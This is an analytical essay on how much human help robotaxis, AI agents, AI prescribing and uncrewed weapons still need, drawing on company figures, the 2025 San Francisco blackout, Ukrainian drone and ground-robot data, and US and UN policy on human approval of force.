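Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, published some of the first figures. In November 2023, shortly after California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, chief executive Kyle Vogt wrote that the company's cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) reported that Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. At 2% to 4%, an assistant who was never idle could have served 25 to 50 cars, so Cruise had more assistants than the minimum, presumably so that cars would not have to wait for help. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

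In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant, more than twice Cruise's ratio. About half the assistants were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The most experienced assistants, who dealt with collisions and the police, were all in the United States.

Waymo would need roughly 300 full-time assistants to keep 70 on duty at all times, because a week has 168 hours and each assistant would cover about 40 of them. Their shifts add up to about 11,800 hours a week. Waymo provided 400,000 rides each week, so the average is less than two minutes of an assistant's shift per ride, including time spent waiting for requests, whereas a taxi driver would be occupied for the whole trip.

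The ratio limits how much time people can spend helping the cars, but it reveals little about how often the cars request help. If Waymo's cars average 15 miles per hour, their 4 million miles a week take about 270,000 hours, and 70 assistants can help for at most about 4% of that time. If each request took 30 seconds, those assistants could answer 1.4 million a week, or one for every three miles driven. The true rate is probably lower, since assistants need some slack. Human Progress published a comment arguing that the ratio proves the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for help, but Waymo's staffing is compatible with requests as frequent as Cruise's, provided they are short.

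All seven companies refused to disclose how often people help. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but gave no figures. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that such numbers could mislead because the industry has no standard way of counting. That is a fair objection to comparing companies, but a company could still publish its own trend.

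Motional, another robotaxi developer, disclosed slightly more. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its cars' remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026, after engineers improved how the cars change lanes and go round objects. If the number of other requests had stayed constant, the total would have fallen by 89%. But Motional disclosed only shares, and the obstacle share would also have fallen if other requests had become much more common.

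Tesla told Markey that its assistants worked in Austin and Palo Alto but not how many there were, so its staffing is unknown. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August 2026 the company's robotaxis in Austin appeared to be running without safety monitors on board. Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that Tesla announced that total in September. Waymo was already driving four times that distance every week in February.

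In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Tesla, finds five interventions by remote operators recorded in federal crash reports. The reports cover only trips that ended in a crash, so they cannot show how often operators step in on ordinary trips.

Staffing ratios can also reflect regulation rather than technical need. Human Progress notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three cars, partly because they worried about taxi drivers' jobs, and later relaxed the rule. Under that rule, a company with 3,000 cars would have needed about 1,000 operators even if the cars never required help.

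### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a junction with dead lights as a four-way stop, and Waymo's cars could do this. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the company had set the cars to ask a human assistant for confirmation in some cases, a precaution from its early deployment.

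According to Waymo's filing to the state's utilities commission (Waymo, 2026), the first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and assistants fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at junctions, and made the congestion worse. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and told the cars to park or return to their depots.

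Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Not all of these stops involved traffic lights that were out, since some cars were stuck in traffic. SFCTA, the county transport authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. It also reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually.

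*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that city officials identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because its cars still had to get out of the way. In seven incidents, stalled Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

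Waymo cars also blocked emergency crews. One stalled car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. A third stood in front of the substation where the power cut began, and firefighters had to move it before more crews could get in.

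Emergency dispatchers called the Waymo hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, for a total of more than two and a half hours. They spent most of that time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. That day they were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

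Koopman had warned about this kind of surge, and it shows that people can be a point of failure in a task that a machine can already do. The cars could usually cross a dark junction, but as a precaution Waymo made some crossings depend on a person's approval. This caused few problems while outages were small, but in the large outage it left cars stopped in the road.

Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars request confirmation. It can now mark a blackout area so that cars there need fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an alert. The company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had also given hotline staff more training and introduced a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars or to say when it would have more capacity.

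Those changes should help in the next blackout, but they don't cover every cause of a surge. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, and a car without a connection cannot reach an assistant, however many are on duty. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. In an earthquake, a map of the blackout would do little to help cars deal with blocked roads, gas leaks and evacuation traffic.

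### AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with many steps, such as finding and fixing a software fault. It can stop and ask for help, as a robotaxi does, and a pause rarely endangers anyone. The more common problem is that it finishes the task badly, so people have to check its work as well as answer its questions.

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of one group of research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Staff had given the agents these tasks, each of which would take a person two to four hours. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI could therefore leave agents largely alone to monitor training but would still need engineers for most serving code.

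The average may understate the agents' progress, because researchers tend to give agents harder tasks as they improve, which lowers the success rate. The average could also overstate how much the need for human help has fallen, because a researcher may spend a long time checking a result that an agent produced unaided.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Both can be true because an engineer can steer a change with one sentence of instructions while an agent writes 500 lines of code. The 88% measures how many changes needed a person, not how many hours people spent on them.

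*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports how often people interrupt the company's programming agent, Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among users in general, newcomers let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

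This is probably because they had moved from being in the loop, where they approved every step, to being on the loop, where they let the agent run and stepped in when it went wrong. People who approve every step have little need to interrupt because they can refuse the next one. Interruptions can therefore rise as supervision falls, so a count of interruptions alone would be misleading.

These figures are old for this field. More recently, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reported that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Unless engineers now work much longer days, they have less than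 a forty-fifth as much time for each line. This is strong evidence that human work per line has fallen, though agents may also write longer code than people would.

### Withdrawing the doctor in stages

In a pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Human oversight is scheduled to decrease in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

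The doctor is in the loop for the first 100 patients. From the 101st onwards the doctor is out of it, because a review after the fact can correct a mistake but cannot stop the prescription. If the AI made no serious mistakes with the first 100 patients, the state could be 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes was below about 3%. If there were still none after 500 patients, the limit would be about 0.6%.

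Checking a weekly sample of prescriptions catches common mistakes quickly but can take months to catch rare ones. If one prescription in 1,000 is harmful and the physician checks 50 a week, finding the first harmful one takes about 20 weeks on average. The risk is acceptable partly because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A wrong choice from that list is much less likely to cause lasting harm than, say, a wrong dose of a heart drug.

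In the first two stages, the physician's workload grows with every patient. After that, it stops growing if the weekly sample has a fixed size, whether the AI treats 1,000 patients or a million. A sample set as a fixed percentage would keep the workload growing in proportion to the number of patients. The sampling rule could therefore determine how many doctors the service needs, even if the AI's performance didn't change.

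### Help per task and total help

Robotaxis and AI agents almost certainly need less and less human help per unit of work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures both suggest a decline, and Waymo reports one without quantifying it. Each company is describing its own product, but Anthropic's engineers would find it hard to produce 45 times as much code if they still spent as long on each piece.

The total amount of help needed also depends on the amount of work, which is growing quickly. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, gives a target of 8,000 for the end of 2026. Starting from the February ratio, the table shows how many assistants Waymo would need if each car required as much help as before, and how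 far help per car would have to fall for 70 assistants to remain enough.

| Cars | Assistants on duty at the February ratio | Fall in help per car needed to stay at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (February 2026) | 70 | – |
| 4,000 (October 2026) | 93 | 25% |
| 8,000 (target for end of 2026) | 187 | 63% |
| 20,000 (target for end of 2027) | 467 | 85% |

To grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months without adding assistants, Waymo would have to halve the help each car needs about every six months. Requests average out across a large fleet, so each assistant can spend less time waiting, except in a surge. The number of assistants will probably still rise for a while, but it will be tiny compared with the number of drivers that 20,000 taxis would need.

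The same reasoning applies to agents. The share of OpenAI's tasks that agents could not finish unaided fell from 77% in March to 54% in October. If researchers gave agents 43% more tasks in October than in March, the number that needed a person stayed the same. At Anthropic, engineers still spend their days directing and reviewing agents, so the company has used the time saved mainly to produce more code. Total human work would fall only if firms ran out of useful tasks for agents, or if agents could direct and review each other.

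Remote assistants are also a small part of the labour behind a robotaxi. Waymo told Markey that its mechanics, cleaners, electricians, security guards and other local workers greatly outnumbered them. Cars need cleaning and tyre repairs however good their driving software is, and this work grows with the number of cars and the distance they travel. It can grow faster than the number of passengers. According to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), Waymo provided more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but its cars drove nearly half their miles with nobody on board. A company whose cars drive so many empty miles could report less help per mile while needing more per ride.

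Comparisons between companies are also weak because each company measures something different. Cruise counted the share of driving time with an assistant connected, Waymo counts people on duty, OpenAI counts tasks finished unaided, and DeepMind counts code changes in which a person took part. Even within one company, if a car sends a question to an assistant but resolves it before the assistant replies, the event might be counted as a request, as an assisted event or not at all.

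California's utilities commission has a common measure for robotaxis, the stoppage event, which it defines as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo objects that only an expert reviewing each stop can tell whether the car needed help. The company volunteered the total for the day of the power cut but treats its regular reports to the commission as confidential. San Francisco has asked the commission to reject such confidentiality claims.

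## Who operates, repairs and supplies uncrewed weapons

Waymo had one assistant on duty for about every 43 cars in February 2026. The US Air Force's early drones had a ratio closer to the reverse. David Cloud of the Los Angeles Times reported in 2011 that it took 168 people to keep one drone in the air around the clock when it was a Predator, a propeller-driven model with cameras and missiles. If each worked 40 hours a week, about 40 were on duty at any moment.

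Pilots and camera operators were a minority of the 168 people. At a base near the war, mechanics armed, fuelled and repaired the aircraft, and a local crew handled take-off and landing. Another crew, usually in the United States, flew the rest of the mission by satellite link, while analysts studied the video. Several aircraft took turns, since one had to fly out while another flew home.

Cloud put the figure at 300 people for the larger Global Hawk drone and fewer than 100 for an F-16 fighter mission. The comparison is unfair to the drones, because a fighter's mission lasts hours and a drone patrol lasts all day. The Predator's total also includes analysts, whom any aircraft gathering that much video would need. Still, operating a drone clearly takes many people, even with no pilot on board.

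Software has since reduced some of this work. The Predator's successor, the Reaper, can take off and land automatically, so fewer people have to be near the war. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven to use software to identify objects in drone video. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven's later software had matched the targeting performance of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps did this in exercises, where its staff were not under attack, so a hundredfold reduction in staff is probably too much to expect in war.

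### Attack drones in Ukraine

Many attack drones in Ukraine are small quadcopters that a pilot steers using video from a camera on the nose. The crew is usually two to four people. One flies the drone, another may navigate or watch the target through a second drone, and someone prepares the batteries and explosives.

Most of these drones miss. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, estimated in 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a foreign volunteer who served in a drone team, wrote that year that about 43% of its flights hit the intended target. The rate fell to 20% to 30% when he included requests the team turned down because of weather, jamming or technical trouble. Few published success rates include missions that never started.

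Machine vision can steer a drone for the last stretch of its flight. The pilot flies most of the way and selects a target on the screen. The software then keeps the drone heading for the target, even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that machine vision raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%.

If each attempt occupies a crew of three for half an hour, a hit at a 15% success rate takes 6.7 attempts on average, or 10 hours of labour. A 75% success rate reduces that to 1.3 attempts and two hours. A crew that already hit its target 40% of the time would need 3.75 hours without the software, so the software would save less than half of its labour. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the crew's earlier success rate, which gives developers a reason to compare their products with crews that had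 the worst results.

Swarm software lets several drones share a task. Alistair MacDonald of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones. People chose the target and the area, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes. The unit needed three people for this instead of nine.

In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets on its own. Investigators can learn from wreckage what computer a drone carried, but not how often it chose the right target.

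| Machine | What it does alone | People before | People during | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted attack drone | Stays level | Plan the flight and arm the drone | Steer it to the target | Check the result and prepare another |
| Drone with machine-vision guidance | Follows a selected target at the end | Do the same, and update the software | Fly most of the way and select the target | Check what it hit |
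| Swarm | Shares out tasks and times the strikes | Set the target and the area | Watch and intervene | Check results and service returning drones |
| Supply or evacuation robot | Follows a set route, on some models | Load it and study the route | Drive it, often with a drone watching from above | Unload, repair or abandon it |
| Armed ground robot | Helps to aim | Arm it and choose its position | Decide when to fire | Reload, recharge and repair it |

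The table leaves out the people who build the machines. A robotaxi lasts for years, but most attack drones fly only once, so each attack uses up some factory labour. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. If each took two hours to assemble, that would keep about 4,500 people in full-time work, not counting the workers, many of them in China, who made the motors, batteries and chips. Better guidance also saves factory labour, because each hit takes fewer drones.

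### Ground robots

Ukraine's ground robots are mostly small remote-controlled carts on wheels or tracks. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a ground-robot battalion, about 95% of the robots' tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2% are combat. The robots travel between the last place a truck can reach at tolerable risk and the front-line positions, a distance soldiers often had to cover on foot.

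The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons a month in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. Soldiers carrying 30 kilograms at a time would need about 10,000 trips to deliver 300 tons. The brigade also reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations.

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). The monthly total doubled about every four months. If each crew of three completed one mission a day, the August total would have required about 2,400 people, plus mechanics. Even several times that number would be a small part of an army of several hundred thousand.

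Robots reduce soldiers' exposure to fire more clearly than they reduce working time. In March 2026, near Pokrovsk, Ukrainian commanders judged a route too dangerous for an ordinary vehicle and sent a robot to fetch a wounded soldier. The round trip of about 24 kilometres took 12 hours. A drone hit the robot on the way and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. The operators may have spent longer on the rescue than stretcher-bearers would have, but no stretcher-bearers had to cross the area.

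Another soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre journey. Bidochko argues that the losses were justified because each failed attempt meant losing a robot rather than a rescue team. People still had to build, prepare and drive all seven robots.

Armed robots are rarer but get more attention. Bidochko describes a July 2026 mission in which an uncrewed boat carried a robot with a machine gun to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot drove ashore and engaged targets. Ukraine's Third Army Corps has said that one of its armed robots held a position for 45 days. The corps said the robot needed maintenance and ammunition about every 48 hours, which means people had to service it more than 20 times.

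### Figures from a war

Nearly all these numbers come from one side in the war. Armies publicise successful operations to raise morale, money and recruits, and the units that give interviews tend to be well equipped. The brigade would have had less reason to publicise its rescue attempts if the seventh robot had failed like the first six.

UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026* gives the defence ministry's total up to early September, which agrees with the monthly figures. Both come from the army's own DELTA system, and the Ukrainian government set up UNITED24, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The definitions are also loose. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* includes combat among the tasks performed in August, while the ministry's breakdown describes the same number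 as supply and evacuation. More importantly, counts of completed missions exclude failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

Official counts can contradict each other. Vivdych (2026) notes in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally since 2022 was only 3,213 in late November. Some of the 4,000 may have been damaged and repaired, or units may have reported the same robot twice. Ukraine also says the losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs, which would mean that soldiers take over when robots run out.

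A Ukrainian battalion commander estimated in November 2026 that ground robots handled about 80% of the Third Army Corps' front-line supply, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*. Reuters could not verify Ukrainian accounts of the corps' recent offensive, though independent analysts had recorded changes in territory. The shift toward robots is credible because several brigades report it and Ukraine is short of soldiers, but the exact share is much less certain.

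### Why the crews remain

Jamming used to be one of the main reasons drones needed skilled pilots, who had to find a route or a frequency that still worked. Machine vision has reduced this need in the last stretch of flight, and cameras that compare the ground with stored maps can help when satellite navigation fails. The two armies also connect drones to their pilots with long, thin fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect. Because this method does not rely on autonomy, it still requires a pilot.

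Autonomy helps less with repairs. A drone may be able to find its target without help, but it can't replace a cracked propeller. If a robot breaks a track, crews have to recover or abandon it. They also have to charge batteries and attach explosives. Machines could do much of this work in a factory, but workshops near the front are dirty, improvised and at risk of attack.

For drones, weather is mainly a problem of physics and sensors. In November 2025, Russian troops moved into Pokrovsk in thick fog that made them hard for Ukrainian drones to see. Better software can extract more information from a poor image, but it can't keep a light quadcopter flying in a gale. When drones are grounded, infantry and artillery have to take over their work, so an army, like a robotaxi company, needs more people for its worst day than for an average one.

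Deception might become a bigger problem as autonomy improves, because a flaw in recognition software can make every drone that uses it attack wooden decoy guns, whereas a pilot who is fooled wastes one drone. People may notice that a supposed gun never moves or leaves tracks. Software can learn these signs too, but the enemy will presumably respond by adding tracks around its decoys.

People also have to recognise when an attack should stop. The 3rd Assault Brigade reported in July 2025 that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots, which led them to Ukrainian lines. Someone watching the video had to understand that the soldiers were surrendering, hold fire and guide them. A civilian hiding in a cellar is harder to recognise because there are fewer clues. Image recognition can help, but a reliable judgement may depend on what happened a minute earlier or outside the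 camera's view. Even if software could judge reliably, law or policy may require a person to decide.

People may be needed longest to adapt weapons to the enemy's changing tactics. Crews alter radios, software and explosives in response to what the other side did last week. AI can already write much of the code, but people still learn what has changed at the front, fit the new part and test it. Crews are also targets. Russia's Rubikon drone units hunt Ukrainian drone crews, so moving soldiers from trenches to control stations makes them safer only if the enemy cannot find the stations.

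### Ships without crews

Repairs are a bigger obstacle at sea, because a ship may be weeks from the nearest mechanic. In 2019 the American company Leidos announced that its uncrewed ship Sea Hunter had navigated by itself from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back, with nobody aboard except when people from an escort vessel made short visits to check the electrical and propulsion systems.

On an ordinary warship, sailors change filters, stop leaks and repair pumps during the voyage. Congress made the US Navy's plans for larger uncrewed ships depend on tests in which engines ran for 720 hours, or 30 days, without maintenance. A long mission requires much more than this. Suppose breakdowns serious enough to end a voyage occur at random, once every M days on average. The chance of completing a voyage of T days is then

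e^(−T/M)

M has to be about 285 days for a 90% chance of completing 30 days, and about nine and a half years for the same chance of completing a year. Machinery that passes a 30-day test may therefore be far from ready for a year at sea.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed its 180-foot ship Defiant from the start to operate at sea with nobody aboard. The ship, christened in August 2025, has no living quarters. Its designers did not expect every part to last, so they gave it enough spare capacity to keep operating, with reduced performance, after losing equipment.

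Spare equipment can make an uncrewed ship much more reliable. If each of four generators has a 30% chance of failing during a voyage and the ship can get home on any one of them, the chance of losing all four is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. This assumes that the generators fail independently, but contaminated fuel could stop all four, and nobody would be aboard to clean the filters.

The repairs then wait until the ship reaches port. DARPA wanted small yards that normally service tugs, workboats and yachts to be able to maintain it. The ships would still need mechanics, but one team could look after several ships in turn without going to sea. Proving the design works will take time. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, a navy would need 29 year-long voyages in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that at least nine in ten such voyages would succeed.

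### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would both buy and use uncrewed systems. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also promised new job specialties and career paths in every military department. The Pentagon aims to establish the command by 1 October 2027 and needs legislation from Congress to do so.

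A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo that the team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, issued on 30 November. They set deadlines of 4 December for directing the services on robotics career fields and 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander. So far the Pentagon has announced types of jobs and dates, but no headcount.

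Much of the Pentagon's early reorganisation for uncrewed weapons puts existing staff under new managers. In July 2026 its *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gave one office oversight of two existing drone organisations but left their personnel and posts where they were. That office now leads Project Agincourt. Each service will have its own component of the new Autonomous Warfare Command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army is converting an existing headquarters into its component (Myers 2026, *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*). An Army memo also puts a single office in charge of buying the Army's priority autonomous systems (Scanlon 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

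The Army has few of the new specialists. Its first ten robotics technicians graduated on 2 October 2026 (Slayton, 2026, *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*). Their 19-week course covered coding, operating uncrewed systems, defending against them and building machines that navigate without GPS. At the end they had to design, print and program a new robot in field conditions. The acting Army secretary has ordered posts for these technicians and for drone specialists in "all applicable Army units", so the number should grow considerably.

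The course prepares its students to change machines as well as run them. The training chief of the Special Forces argues that autonomy requires more than drone pilots and mechanics (Tucker, 2026, *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation*). Project Agincourt's leaders take a similar view and plan to judge the new organisation by how quickly a problem at the front gets a solution that works there (*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). These plans assume that the enemy will keep creating exceptions for people to handle.

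### Always soldiers, or fewer soldiers

Some people in the industry believe this work is permanent. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* argues that military AI needs a "permanent human-on or human-in-the-loop architecture" to check its accuracy and handle edge cases that machines cannot solve alone. Scale AI became known for selling human-labelled data to AI developers, so it would profit if armies agreed. The evidence from Ukraine supports the claim that people are necessary now, but it can't show that they always will be. For example, jamming recently seemed a strong reason to keep a pilot in control throughout the flight, but it is already a weaker one.

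There is better evidence that each task needs fewer people. A swarm crew of three replaced nine people, and machine vision cuts the number of attempts needed per hit. The jobs also change, from carrying supplies and holding trenches to driving robots, repairing them and rewriting their software. In *‘We don’t have infantry’*, Livingstone (2026) describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold because Russia has many more soldiers.

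Armies won't necessarily shrink as machines need fewer people. Ukraine uses robots largely to make up for a shortage of soldiers, and its commanders told Reuters that combining aerial drones and ground robots could ease it. As with robotaxis and AI agents, needing fewer people per machine may lead to more machines. An army at war will want more swarms for as long as its enemy is adding them, whereas a taxi company eventually runs out of passengers. The size of the force then depends on money, recruits and the enemy, and only partly on how many people each machine needs.

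Some jobs have hardly changed. Two-person Ukrainian teams still search buildings for infiltrators, sometimes hiding for hours from Russian drones, according to a Kyiv Independent report that EconoTimes summarised. Tracked uncrewed vehicles struggle with stairs, rubble and closed doors. Humanoid robots may eventually handle these obstacles, but they would have to do so under attack.

To refute the claim that armies will always need soldiers, a robotic force would have to take ground, hold it, and supply and repair itself there without human help. The Third Army Corps' robot held its position for 45 days but needed human help every two days. If that interval grew to a month, far fewer soldiers could hold the same line, and their refusal to serve would take much longer to have an effect.

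## Human approval of the use of force

Crews repair and reload uncrewed weapons because machines cannot yet do that work. But a weapon that can find and follow a target can usually fire at it too, so a person approves the shot because a law, an order or a contract requires it. Whether people keep this role therefore depends little on what machines can do. Ship-defence guns with no AI have fired without approval of each target for more than 40 years, while far more capable software in American headquarters still passes its suggestions to an officer. A government could remove that officer with a software update, or keep the post long after officers stop improving the decisions.

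### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets once activated, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

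The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, as Michael Santoro, a professor of management, points out in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. It also does not specify when people must exercise their judgement, which could be when engineers set a weapon's limits, when a commander launches it, or just before it fires. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that this vagueness is deliberate, because the phrase has to fit every kind of system and keep people responsible however autonomous a weapon is.

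Other parts of the directive are more specific. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against very fast attacks do not need this review. The deputy defence secretary can waive it for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

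The policy around the directive changed in 2026. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June President Trump told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. Bloomberg reported the same month, according to the Russian site Life.ru, that AI was expected to have a larger role under revised American targeting doctrine. But the 2023 text was still the rule on autonomous weapons in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

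Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating because nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The Pentagon could update the definitions, or just as easily loosen the rule, without asking Congress, because the directive is an internal policy.

### Talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been negotiating a draft known as the rolling text and must report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

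Many of the governments involved favour a two-tier approach that would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as those whose effects a commander cannot predict, and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on where and for how long other autonomous weapons may operate. Campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase appeals to them because it rules out having a person merely press a button, but states have not agreed on what makes control meaningful.

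The major military powers are the main obstacle to a treaty. Russia holds that existing law is enough. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, and India has called a binding treaty premature. China has said that it supports a ban, but in a 2018 paper it defined the banned weapons narrowly, including only weapons that cannot be stopped once started, which hardly any army would want. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 156 to 5 for a resolution urging progress towards an agreement. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had not opposed a similar resolution a year earlier.

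### Anthropic and the Pentagon

For a few months in 2026, a major dispute about autonomous weapons concerned a clause in a software contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of the dispute.

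In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. This mattered because American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" leaves the question of human approval to the Pentagon and its directive.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He later said publicly that some uses were beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do". That reason for keeping a person involved would weaken as the models improved. Anthropic's objection to surveillance was different, because a more capable model would make surveillance more intrusive.

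On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The designation would imply that Claude was a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply that Claude was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

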